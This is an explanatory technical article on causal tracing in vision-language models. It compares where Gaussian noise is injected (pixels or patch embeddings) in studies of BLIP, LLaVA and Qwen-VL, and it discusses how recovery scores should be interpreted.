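# Gaussian noise corruption of image pixels and patch embeddings in causal tracing

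## Causal tracing and the places where noise can enter an image model

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a neural network matter for a particular answer. An experimenter damages the input so that the network no longer gives the answer, copies one internal state from the undamaged run into the damaged run, and measures how well this restores the answer. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained networks perform. It is a form of activation patching, which overwrites a network's internal values with values from another run.

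Researchers developed causal tracing on language models, where the input is a sentence. From 2023 they applied it to vision-language models, which take an image and text and produce text. A common way to corrupt the image has been to apply Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, either to the pixels or to vectors the model computes from them. The choice determines which parts of the model a trace can examine, but papers' descriptions of where the noise enters often fit two different places.

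### Three runs and a ratio

These networks are transformers, which process input as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, in the case of text) and hold one vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Every layer updates these vectors in two ways. Attention updates the vector at each position using vectors from other positions, and a small network, the MLP, works on each position separately. The vector at one token after one layer is an activation, and each combination of token and layer is a site where an experimenter can overwrite the activation.

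A trace needs three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the intact input, and the experimenter stores every activation and the probability of the correct answer. In the corrupted run, the model processes the damaged input, and that probability drops. In the restored run, the model processes the damaged input again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one site with its stored clean value. Later computation proceeds as usual from this mixture of damaged and undamaged states. Repeating the restored run for each site produces a map of the model, usually drawn as a heatmap with tokens on one axis and layers on the other.

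The recovery score puts the result of each restored run on a common scale:

recovery score = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the photograph shows a brown cow and the question asks for the animal's colour. The model gives "brown" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, a drop of 0.70. Restoring one activation raises the probability to 0.45, which recovers 0.35 of the drop, so the score is 0.35/0.70, or 0.50. A score of 0 means that restoring the activation did not change the probability, and a score of 1 means that restoring it alone returned the probability to its clean-run value.

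Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, expected scores to fall between 0 and 1, but the formula does not limit them to that range. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, computed the same ratio on an image-text similarity score instead of an answer probability, and they note that restoring a clean state can overshoot the clean value. Restoration can also move the output further from its clean value, which makes the score negative. They report a maximum contribution of −0.49 for SmolVLM, a small model that they damaged with blur and ran only once.

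The ratio also doesn't show how much the corruption lowered the probability. If the clean probability is 0.80, the corrupted one 0.78 and the restored one 0.79, the score is again 0.50, although restoration raised the probability by only 0.01. Some studies therefore report the difference in probability between the restored and corrupted runs. Scores from different sites do not add up to 1, because each comes from a separate run and restoring a state early in the model also affects many later sites.

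### The recipe from GPT

Gaussian noise corruption in causal tracing came from work on text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a language model stores facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model continues with "Seattle", and they looked for the internal states that carry that association from the name to the answer. If a fact has a location in the model, it should be possible to change it there, and they wanted to do this too. They used causal tracing to decide which layers to try, then rewrote the weights of a single middle-layer MLP so that the model would place the Space Needle in another city.

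To make the model lose the fact, they left the sentence unchanged but added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. The noise added to each one was a random vector with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. They drew the noise ten times for every sentence.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, could already complete, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, raised it to 15.0%. Meng and colleagues reported such gains as differences, but dividing the 6.5-point gain by the 18.5-point drop gives a recovery score of about 0.35. (The paper's main text gives a larger gain for that site,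 8.7 points, which would make the score about 0.47.) Restoring the last activation at the last token always returns the clean prediction, but this is trivial because the model computes its answer from that activation. The recovery from the middle layers, at a site well before the answer, was surprising.

Two features of this experiment change when the method moves to images. With text, the noise was added to only a few tokens in the sentence. It also had only one natural place to enter at the input, because a word is discrete and can't take noise until the embedding turns it into a vector. An image consists of numbers from the start, and it passes through several more numerical forms before the model combines it with the question.

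### The path of an image through the model

A digital colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. A preprocessing step resizes the image and rescales these numbers before a model uses them. For BLIP, one of the two models that recur in this literature, the software library Bumblebee resizes images to 384 by 384 pixels by default, then normalises each colour channel by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. A BLIP configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face specifies multiplying every pixel value by 1/255 before normalisation, which brings the values between 0 and 1, and lists channel standard deviations of about 0.26 to 0.28.

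Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 equals noise of 25.5 on the original scale from 0 to 255, and it becomes about 0.37 once the channels are normalised. A reported noise level of 0.1 on the pixels can therefore refer to disturbances that differ nearly fourfold in strength, depending on whether the experimenter added the noise before or after normalisation.

The normalised image goes to the image encoder, which in both BLIP and LLaVA, the other recurring model, is a Vision Transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which treats pieces of an image as a language model treats words. The encoder cuts an image of height H and width W into HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels. With 384-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, there are 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.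 One trained matrix, the same for all patches, maps each patch's numbers to a vector. The encoder adds a position embedding to each vector to mark where the patch was in the image, and puts one extra vector in front, the class token, which comes to represent the whole image. The 577 vectors then pass through the encoder's layers, 12 in the Base size and 24 in the Large. Attention mixes the positions in each layer, so the output vector at a given patch's position can hold information from anywhere in the image.

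*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two families of models by how the encoder's output reaches the language model. One family feeds it into the language model's layers through cross-attention, and the other projects it into the language model's input.

*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) belongs to the cross-attention family. It adds an attention step to every block of the text encoder, through which the word positions draw on the image vectors. For visual question answering, this question encoder combines the question with the image and passes its output to a decoder that generates the answer. Each block of the question encoder attends to the same image vectors, which never join the sequence of words.

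LLaVA takes the projection route. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) multiplied the output vectors of the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, by a trained matrix. This gave them the same length as the word embeddings of Vicuna, an open language model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes version 1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer MLP and raised the image resolution to 336 pixels. With patches 14 pixels wide, this again gives 576 patches. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The 576 projected visual tokens join the words of the question in the input sequence, and the language model processes them together through ordinary self-attention.

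Inside LLaVA's language model, every visual token has its own position at each of the 32 layers, so a researcher can restore the part of the image that shows the cow and leave the meadow corrupted. In BLIP's question encoder, a researcher can restore states only at the positions of the question's words. Both models are old by the standards of 2026, but interpretability researchers still use them. Kumar S and colleagues included LLaVA among the models they traced this year.

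### Five injection points

An injection point is the place where the noise enters. Four of the five lie along the path just described. The fifth is in text-to-image models, which turn a caption into a picture.

| Injection point | What the noise disturbs | Where restoration can show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image, before or after normalisation | Image encoder and everything after it |
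| Input patch embeddings | One vector per patch, before the first encoder layer | Image encoder and everything after it |
| Output patch embeddings | One vector per patch, after the encoder | The projector, if there is one, and the text layers |
| Projected visual tokens | The encoder's output after its mapping into the language model's input | The language model |
| Caption word embeddings | The vectors for the words of a caption | The caption encoder and the image generator |

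The right-hand column follows from the design of the three runs. Restoring an activation can only repair damage that happened upstream of it. If the noise enters after the image encoder, the encoder's states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and copying one onto the other changes nothing. Every site in the encoder would score 0, however much the model depends on it. Kumar S and colleagues wanted to trace the image encoder, so they added noise to the image. Palit and colleagues corrupted the vectors passing from BLIP's image encoder to its question encoder, and their traces cover only the text side.

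After adding noise to an image's pixels, researchers can restore states in either the image encoder or the language model. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added noise to the whole image and restored states only in the language model. Their scores, called Recovery Rates, therefore concern how the language model handles a noisy image that the encoder has already processed.

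These set-ups are hard to tell apart because papers use "patch embedding" in two senses. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use it for the output of the first projection, before any encoder layer. *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) does the same and calls the encoder's outputs "output image tokens". Palit and colleagues write that they corrupt all 577 "patch embeddings" of an image, but they mean the encoder's outputs. This is clear only from their remark that the corruption happens just before the question encoder, because 576 patches and a class token make 577 vectors at both ends of the image encoder. In BLIP, twelve layers of attention separate the two places, so noise with the same standard deviation is a different intervention at each. The terms "input patch embedding" and "output patch embedding" distinguish them.

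### Why images invited noise

In text, an experimenter can corrupt a prompt by changing a word instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). For their factual prompts, they used symmetric token replacement, building 145 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens and different correct answers, so that either sentence in a pair could serve as the corrupted version of the other. The equal length matters because patching copies activations position by position. The corrupted sentence is still an ordinary sentence, and the experimenter knows which wrong answer to expect from it.

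A word such as "Seattle" can be replaced with another word from the vocabulary, but there is no comparable list of images that would supply a copy of a given photograph with only the puppy changed to a goat. Two photographs of the same size yield the same number of patches, so their positions correspond formally, but patch 200 may show an ear in one and grass in the other. Copying that patch's activation from one to the other then changes much more than the animal.

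Corrupting an image with noise doesn't require finding a second image to compare it with. Each patch covers the same part of the scene in the clean and corrupted versions, and the procedure works on any image with only one number to set. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) attributed the small amount of patching work on multimodal models to the lack of a semantic method of corrupting images, and proposed one that uses pairs of natural images differing in one attribute.

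Moving from words to images also meant corrupting many more tokens. A GPT trace usually adds noise to fewer than five tokens, as Basu and colleagues point out, whereas LLaVA has 576 visual tokens. When they added noise to all of these and to the words in the question that refer to the image, they found it difficult to recover the model's clean answer by restoring layers. They instead left the image intact and edited the question. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the model no longer needed the image to answer.

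The idea of corrupting the image itself is slightly older than these experiments. Rohan Pandey's *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) outlined a trace that would corrupt the image in a visual question-answering model and restore hidden states one by one, but it didn't specify the type of corruption. Later that year, Pandey and three other researchers built the BLIP tool, which used Gaussian noise.

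## Noise on patch embeddings: the BLIP study

Palit and colleagues studied how BLIP answers questions about images, using what they presented as the first tool for causal tracing in a vision-language model. They closely followed the procedure Meng and colleagues used on GPT, but corrupted the image instead of the subject's name. Restoration helped mainly in the last layers, whereas in GPT it also helped at a site in the middle layers. How much this reveals about BLIP depends partly on what the noise did to the image, and the paper's descriptions of the noise are inconsistent.

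### Two hundred colour questions

The dataset, COCO-QA, pairs photographs with questions that have one-word answers. Palit and colleagues took the questions about colour, location and counting from the training set and tested BLIP on each group without training it further. BLIP answered 80.23% of the colour questions correctly, 26.30% of the location questions and 3.27% of the counting questions. The location and counting scores are low partly because BLIP's answers differ in format from the expected ones. BLIP tends to give numbers as digits while the dataset uses words, so a correct "2" is marked wrong when the expected answer is "two". Its location answers also differ in structure.

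Palit and colleagues traced only the colour questions because they wanted to explain something that BLIP does well. Good performance also matters for the recovery score, which divides by the drop in the correct answer's probability caused by corruption. If the model gives that answer little probability on the intact image, the drop is close to zero. Meng and colleagues had kept only facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete, but Palit and colleagues do not mention a similar filter for the 200 colour questions they averaged over. At 80.23% accuracy, a random draw of 200 would include about 40 that BLIP gets wrong even with the intact image.

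### From the corrupted image to a grid of scores

Palit and colleagues put two copies of a photograph's output patch embeddings in a batch and corrupted all 577 vectors in the second copy. These included the class token's vector, which would otherwise have given the question encoder an undamaged summary of the image. Because they corrupted the cow and meadow patches alike, the trace could not show which part of the photograph supplied the colour.

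The question encoder has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Palit and colleagues restored the state at one layer and one question token at a time, so a question of ten tokens needed 120 restored runs. They then did the same in the answer decoder, which also has 12 layers. They converted the results to recovery scores and averaged them over ten runs per question.

The BLIP study restored a token's whole state after a layer, so a high score does not show whether cross-attention, self-attention or the MLP in that layer was responsible. A later paper by Golovanevsky and colleagues, with Palit as a co-author, describes the study as focused on MLP layers in the decoder. But the 2023 paper describes restoring whole states in both the question encoder and the decoder.

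### Recovery in the last layers

In the question encoder, only layer 11 had a sizeable effect, which appeared at every token. In the decoder, the effect was strongest in layers 9 to 11. Palit and colleagues presented these results as heatmaps for two example questions and for the average over all 200, but did not include a table of scores.

They offered two possible explanations. Vision may not matter to BLIP's computation until the final layer, with the model processing the image and question independently until then. Or the final layers may override what the earlier ones computed, in which case the earlier layers could still contribute weakly to the answer.

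BLIP's architecture makes the first reading unlikely but does not rule it out. Every block of the text encoder attends to the image, so the first reading would require the trained model to make almost no use of eleven of the twelve cross-attention steps. The second reading requires only that later layers can undo an earlier repair, which was possible in this experiment because each of them attends to the corrupted image again.

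A low score for a single restored state is also weak evidence that the layer is unimportant. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of one MLP or one attention module at a time in GPT-2 XL, the effects were generally negligible, so they restored ten consecutive layers together and found a strong effect from the MLPs. Palit and colleagues restored one state at one token while the corruption persisted at all the others, and suggested restoring the clean image embedding at several points as a next step.

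The high scores at the end of each block need similar caution. As in GPT, restoring the final state at the position that produces the answer returns the clean prediction, so part of the effect in the decoder's layer 11 is guaranteed. The effect in layers 9 and 10 is not guaranteed, because later decoder layers can still use corrupted question states.

Layer 11 of the question encoder is an intermediate case. The decoder can attend to all of its outputs directly, so restoring one token there gives the decoder one clean vector among several corrupted ones. This may not recover the clean answer, but no later encoder layer can corrupt the restored vector. This explanation fits the finding that the effect appeared at every token. If self-attention and cross-attention have already spread the colour across the question, a clean final vector at "of" can help the decoder as well as one at "animal".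 If so, the peak marks the last place where the encoder holds the answer, and is little evidence of where the encoder computed it. Golovanevsky and colleagues later found important middle layers in BLIP when they corrupted images by replacing them with similar ones.

### What the noise was

Palit and colleagues write that they corrupted the image by "adding noise" to its 577 embeddings, but in the next sentence they describe multiplying the embedding of each patch by noise. For each image, they sampled this multiplier, "a single instance of noise" ε, from N(1, ν), a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation ν. In a later equation for the average score at a given noise level, they write the corrupted embedding as νE, which is the clean embedding E multiplied by the noise level ν instead of the sampled ε.

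These are three different operations:

- Addition: E + ε, as in the GPT study.
- Random multiplication: εE, with ε drawn from N(1, ν).
- Fixed multiplication: νE, with nothing random in it.

The rest of the paper makes the third reading unlikely. Multiplying by a fixed ν would give the same corrupted image every time, so averaging over ten runs would be pointless. It would also leave the image unchanged at ν = 1, which is within the range of 0.1 to 30 that Palit and colleagues tested before settling on ν = 5. They remark that at ν = 0 they would be patching from clean runs into clean runs, but νE would then set every embedding to zero. The equation is probably shorthand for "corrupted at noise level ν".

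The remark about ν = 0 is consistent with both of the other readings. Multiplying by a draw from N(1, 0), which is always 1, leaves the embedding unchanged, as does adding zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0. The mean of 1 is better evidence, because a multiplier with that mean leaves the embedding unchanged on average, while additive noise normally has a mean of 0. Random multiplication is therefore the most coherent reading, and "adding noise" is a loose description of it.

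Even then, "a single instance" could mean several things. It could be one number that multiplies the whole image. In the default BLIP configuration of Hugging Face's Transformers software library, an embedding has 768 coordinates, so the instance could also be a list of 768 multipliers, the same for every patch. Or it could be an array with a separate multiplier for every coordinate of every patch, 443,136 in all. The wording fits a single number most naturally, but a programmer might equally call one random array a single instance.

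Palit and colleagues' published description doesn't specify the operation or the number of noise draws, but they released the tool as open source, and the line of code that draws the noise would show both. Golovanevsky and colleagues, who used the older method as a baseline, mention only Gaussian noise on image embeddings and give no formula.

### If one number multiplied the whole image

Suppose the tool drew one number per image. At ν = 5, the multiplier is ε = 1 + 5z, where z is a standard normal variable. The multiplier is negative when z is below −0.2, in about 42% of draws. Its mean is 1, but its root-mean-square size is √(1² + 5²) = √26, or about 5.1.

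The runs would then differ greatly. Half the draws exceed 1 and enlarge every embedding without changing its direction. Another 34% fall below −1, which enlarges the embeddings and reverses their direction. The remaining 16% lie between −1 and 1 and shrink them. About 8% of draws fall between 0.5 and 1.5, close enough to 1 that they may barely corrupt the image. Ten independent draws for a question have about a 56% chance of including at least one in this range.

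Near-clean draws matter because the recovery score divides by the drop in probability. If a draw of 1.05 lowers the probability of "brown" from 0.80 to 0.79, a restored run that ends at 0.77 scores −2. One such run can outweigh several ordinary ones in an average of the scores. Averaging the probabilities before dividing would avoid most of the problem, but the paper does not specify the order.

A single multiplier also removes no information from the image, unless it is exactly 0. The angles between patch embeddings and their relative lengths stay the same, and dividing by the multiplier recovers the clean embeddings. Meng and colleagues added noise so that GPT would lose some information about the subject. Here the embeddings would still contain the cow's colour, and BLIP would fail only to the extent that its question encoder cannot use vectors of the wrong length or sign.

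### Sharpened and reversed attention

The effect on cross-attention can be worked out exactly for the first layer. The vector at each word position produces a query, and each image vector produces a key and a value. The dot product of the query with the key of patch j, divided by a constant, gives that patch a score s_j. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

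weight of patch j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i)

The word position then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its patch's weight.

The implementation of BLIP in MMPretrain, an open-source library of image models, passes the image embeddings straight to the question encoder for cross-attention. If nothing normalises them on the way, multiplying every embedding by ε multiplies every key by ε as well. (A constant term in the keys would add the same amount to every patch's score, and the softmax ignores that.) In the first layer the queries come from the question alone and do not change, so the new weights are

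weight of patch j = exp(ε·s_j) / Σ exp(ε·s_i)

In a simplified example, an image has three patches instead of 577, showing the cow, a fence and the sky. The patches' scores for the word "animal" are 2, 1 and 0, respectively.

| Multiplier ε | Cow | Fence | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | below 0.1% |
| −1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| −5 | below 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

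A multiplier between 0 and 1 flattens attention, and one above 1 sharpens it, but in both cases the cow still gets the most weight. A negative multiplier reverses the ranking, so the least relevant patch gets the most weight. At −5, the word "animal" attends almost entirely to the sky.

The values change too. At ε = 5, the word position receives roughly five times the cow's value vector, and at ε = −5 it receives roughly five times the sky's, with the sign reversed. In BLIP's text encoder, as in BERT, each attention step adds its result to the vector already at the word position and then normalises the sum. When the image contribution is several times its usual size, the question makes up a smaller share of that sum, so even a positive multiplier can do damage.

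In later layers, the queries already depend on the altered image, so the attention weights are no longer a simple function of the clean ones. But the keys still have the same multiplier, so for any given query, a negative ε still reverses the patch order that the clean keys would give.

A trace with this kind of noise would therefore average over two different interventions. In about 58% of runs, BLIP would attend to the right patches with the wrong strength, and might often still answer "brown". In the other 42%, it would attend to the wrong patches, and their contents would be negated. Plotting the corrupted probability against the multiplier would show whether BLIP behaves differently in the two cases, but Palit and colleagues report only averages.

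### Separate multipliers and additive noise

With a separate multiplier for each coordinate, extreme multipliers largely cancel out within a vector. About 42% of the coordinates change sign, and unless a few coordinates dominate, nearly every corrupted vector is about 5.1 times as long as the clean one. The average multiplier is still 1, so the cosine between the corrupted and clean vectors is about 1/5.1, or 0.2, an angle of about 79 degrees. A single multiplier for the whole vector makes this angle exactly 0 or 180 degrees. With separate multipliers, the results would vary much less between runs, and hardly any run would be close to clean.

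Whether the patches share their multipliers still matters. If all 577 patches use the same 768 multipliers, two patches with similar embeddings remain similar after corruption, because the noise distorts both in the same way. If each patch gets its own multipliers, even identical patches become different, and BLIP loses much of the information about which parts of the image resemble each other.

Additive noise can produce the same overall distortion as multiplicative noise. If an embedding's coordinates have a typical size of 1, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 also makes the vector about 5.1 times as long and turns it by about 79 degrees. But additive noise disturbs every coordinate by a similar amount, while multiplicative noise disturbs each in proportion to its size. When the noise is multiplicative, a coordinate of 4 receives noise with a standard deviation of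 20, one of 0.01 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one of 0 stays at 0.

Because the noise is proportional to the embedding, ν = 5 means the same thing for a model with large embeddings as for one with small ones. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, had to measure the spread of GPT's token embeddings before setting the strength of their noise. But multiplicative noise also leaves in place any information that depends on which coordinates are close to zero, whereas additive noise would cover it up.

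In cross-attention, independent additive noise shifts each patch's score by its own random amount instead of scaling all the scores by a common factor. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 3 in the example above, the cow, with a score of 2, still outranks the sky, with a score of 0, in about 68% of draws. Other patches also change rank, but not all together, and with hundreds of patches an exact reversal of the whole order is practically impossible.

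If the experimenter instead adds the same noise vector to every patch, the ranking does not change. Every key moves by the same amount, so all the scores for a given query change equally and the softmax returns the clean weights. In the first layer, the noise then reaches the word positions only as a constant added to the values. "A single instance of noise" would therefore reverse attention if Palit and colleagues multiplied by one negative number, but would leave first-layer attention unchanged if they added one vector.

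Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the form of the noise by trying uniform noise and Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the token embeddings. Both lowered the probability of the correct answer enough to run a trace, although the effects were smaller than with their standard noise. Neither test used a multiplier shared by all the corrupted vectors, so the robustness they found does not apply to BLIP if the tool drew one number per image.

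The peak in layer 11 of BLIP's question encoder would probably appear under any of these schemes, because a clean vector there goes straight to the decoder however the image was damaged. The low scores in the earlier layers are more open to doubt. A clean state restored at layer 5 supplies a sensible query to layer 6. With a positive multiplier, that query would still give the most weight to the patches showing the cow, but with a negative one it gives the most weight to the patches it would normally ignore.

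## Noise on pixels: tracing object recognition in LLaVA and Qwen-VL

Li and colleagues added noise to the pixels and traced LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, which keep visual tokens in the same sequence as the question. Restoring clean activations helped at the visual tokens in early layers and at the last token in late layers. Effects were also strong in the middle layers, whereas the BLIP trace had found sizeable effects only near the end. Later experiments on LLaVA support this broad pattern. The exact scores are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues did not report the noise strength and measured only the probability of "yes".

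### Seven groups of tokens

The trace used 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each photograph, Li and colleagues asked about objects it contained, with questions such as "Is there a cow in the image?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. They computed the recovery scores from the probability of "yes".

Li and colleagues separately restored a layer's attention output, its MLP output, and the hidden state, which is the whole vector at a position after the layer. As in GPT, a low score for a single attention or MLP output is weak evidence that that output is unimportant, because the rest of the vector stays corrupted.

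They sorted the tokens into seven groups:

- visual tokens before the object in the sequence
- visual tokens that show the object
- visual tokens after the object
- text tokens near the boundary with the image
- the words that name the object
- later words in the prompt
- the last token

With three outputs, 32 layers and seven groups, a full trace takes 672 restored runs per question. Restoring each of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens separately would take more than 55,000.

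The grouping makes some scores hard to compare, because the last token is a single vector while an object that fills a quarter of the picture covers 144 visual tokens. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* that group size alone can produce an effect. They damaged images so that LLaVA answered wrongly, then restored visual tokens at the language model's input. Restoring about 127 tokens in random order recovered half as many answers as restoring all 576. When they first ranked the tokens by estimated influence on the answer, restoring 11 was enough to recover the same number.

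Li and colleagues treated the visual tokens before the object as a control group. These tokens may carry information about the object, because attention in the image encoder has already mixed the patches. The groups are even less clear in Qwen-VL-Chat, which compresses the encoder's output into 256 tokens that can each contain information from the whole image. Li and colleagues don't explain how they decided which of these tokens show the object.

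### From the image to the last token

Restoring hidden states helped mainly at the visual tokens in layers 0 to 10 and at the last token in layers 18 to 31. Restoring attention outputs had its strongest effect at the last token in the middle layers. Li and colleagues also measured attention weights over 3,000 questions and found that the last token's attention to the object's patches and to its name rose sharply around layer 15. They concluded that the last token gathers information from the image and the question in these layers.

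Restoring MLP outputs helped at the object's visual tokens in early layers, at the words naming the object in middle layers, and at the last token in deep layers. Li and colleagues interpret this as local visual features first combining with the text and then accumulating into an answer. The trace supports this order of positions, but it measures only the probability of "yes", so it does not show what kind of feature an MLP adds at each stage.

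The movement from image to last token follows partly from the models' design. At the input to the language model, only the visual tokens differ between the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring all of them must return the clean answer. After the final layer, the model computes its answer from the last token alone. Any model of this type must therefore show this movement, but the trace can reveal how deep in the model it happens and which words the information passes through.

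For LLaVA, Bhutani and colleagues found a similar depth using a different measure. They took multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly with the clean image and wrongly with a damaged one, and counted how many correct answers returned after restoration. Restoring all the visual tokens lost half its effect at about layer 10.0. Restoring all the tokens that follow the image first recovered more than half the answers at about layer 8.7. In the layers between, restoring either group alone recovered the correct answer to many questions.

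The depth at which image restoration lost half its effect changed little with the type of damage. Within each of seven models on the same benchmark, it moved by at most 1.44 layers across Gaussian noise, blur and low light. It varied much more between models. It was about layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL and about layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4, which has no image encoder. The ranges that Li and colleagues report are therefore a poor guide to other models, even if they are right for LLaVA.

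This comparison also makes the jump in attention at layer 15 harder to interpret, because a large attention weight on the cow's patches does not establish that the model still depends on them. By that layer, restoring LLaVA's visual tokens no longer repaired most answers in the multiple-choice experiment, so the last token probably gets much of the information used for the answer from the words.

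The wording of the question matters too. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, copied states between runs on two intact images of different objects. When they asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name the object in one word, the model took the object's identity directly from the visual tokens, and copying the states of the question's words had no effect at any layer. When the prompt listed the possible answers, copying the question-word states changed many of the model's responses. The question in Li's trace names the object and lists both permitted answers, so the results describe how a model checks for a named object and may not apply when the model has to find the name itself.

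### What the probability of "yes" measures

Every object in the trace was present, so the correct answer was always "yes". Noise can lower the probability of "yes" by hiding the cow. It can also make the model more likely to answer "no" about any object because the picture is hard to make out. The recovery score combines the two effects.

Questions about absent objects would help show whether restoring a site recovers information about a specific object or a general tendency to say "yes". Suppose noise lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.40 for a cow in the picture, and from 0.20 to 0.05 for a horse that is not in it. Restoring one site raises the cow's probability to 0.65, a recovery score of 0.50. If the same restoration raises the horse's probability to 0.125, also a score of 0.50, the site has restored a general tendency to say "yes". If the horse's probability stays at 0.05,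 the site carries information specific to the cow. Li and colleagues report no such comparison.

*Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models*, the 2023 thesis that outlined a trace with corrupted images, raised this problem before their study. Its trace was also meant to score yes-or-no answers. The thesis proposed using Winoground, a test that pairs two images with two captions containing the same words in a different order, to check whether the trace had found states that represent the scene or only states involved in answering "yes" or "no".

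A general shift towards "no" probably does not explain where the effects appeared in LLaVA, since Bhutani and colleagues found them at a similar depth with multiple-choice answers. The shift could still have raised or lowered individual scores, by more at some sites than at others.

### Injecting middle-layer activations

Li and colleagues then used the trace to reduce hallucination, in which a model reports objects that are not in the image. Their method works during ordinary use, on images without added noise. It takes the last token's attention and MLP outputs from the layers with the highest recovery scores and adds them to the same outputs in later layers. For the attention output a at layer l, the sum is

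new a(l) = a(l) + λ · Σ r(k) · a(k)

where k runs over the chosen source layers before l, r(k) is the recovery score of layer k, and λ is a tuned constant. The method then rescales the result to the length of the original a(l), so the injection changes the direction of the output and not its size. The standard version uses three source layers and ten target layers for each type of output.

They tested the method on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in images. Its adversarial questions ask about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on that part of POPE.

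| Version | Accuracy | Change from unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.96% | – |
| Full method | 85.17% | +6.21 points |
| Without weighting by recovery score | 84.42% | +5.46 |
| First ten layers only | 78.46% | −0.50 |
| Last ten layers only | 80.42% | +1.46 |
| One source layer instead of three | 82.92% | +3.96 |
| Attention outputs only | 84.93% | +5.97 |
| MLP outputs only | 85.07% | +6.11 |

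With injection, the F1 score, which combines missed objects with false reports, rose from 77.57 to 84.18. Because half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, both error rates can be calculated from accuracy and F1. By this calculation, the unmodified model said "yes" to about 73% of the objects that were present and 15% of those that were absent, compared with about 79% and 9% with injection. The improvement therefore did not come just from saying "yes" more often, and the injected activations seem to carry information about particular objects, which the trace alone could not establish.

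The results for the first and last ten layers support the choice of middle layers. But Li and colleagues did not test randomly chosen middle layers, so the test does not show whether the exact ranking within the middle matters.

The test provides even less evidence about the sizes of the effects. Without the recovery scores as weights, the method kept 88% of its gain. The three source layers were those with the highest scores, and these scores may have been so close that weighting by them could make little difference. Li and colleagues also retuned λ for every version, which could compensate for removing the weights. The test doesn't rank attention against the MLPs either, since each type of output produced nearly the whole gain by itself. POPE's standard adversarial set has 3,000 questions, so the gap of 0.10 points between the MLP-only version and the full method is about three answers.

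The method also helped newer models, but by less. POPE accuracy rose from 88.49% to 89.04% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 86.67% to 87.69% for InternVL2-8B.

### How to specify pixel noise

Li and colleagues call their noise "controlled" but do not report its standard deviation or how many noise samples they drew per image. They also do not say whether they added the noise before or after normalisation, or whether they clipped the result. The paper does not link to code, and its record in the AAAI proceedings lists no supplement, so another researcher could repeat the procedure but could not match the amount of damage.

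Researchers first need to specify whether the noise level is measured before or after pixel normalisation, because the same number means nearly four times as much noise before it as after. With CLIP-style normalisation, noise of 0.1 added afterwards is only about 0.027 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 7 steps out of 255.

Resizing can change the noise strength even more. When software shrinks an image, each new pixel averages several old ones, so independent noise partly cancels out. For example, shrinking a noisy square photograph from 3,360 pixels wide to LLaVA's 336 by averaging blocks of 10 by 10 pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation to a tenth. The model then receives a much cleaner picture than the stated noise scale suggests. Adding the noise after resizing avoids the problem.

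An ordinary image file cannot store values below 0 or above 255, so noise added to its pixels usually has to be clipped. If pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 leaves a white pixel unchanged in half of the draws and darkens it in the other half, which lowers its average value to about 0.88. Black pixels become lighter by the same amount on average. Clipped noise therefore reduces the picture's contrast as well as adding speckle. At very large standard deviations, nearly every value ends up at 0 or 1, and increasing the noise further has little effect. Noise added after normalisation is not limited in this way unless the experimenter clips it, so it can push values far outside the normalised range of an ordinary image, which is about −1.8 to 2.1.

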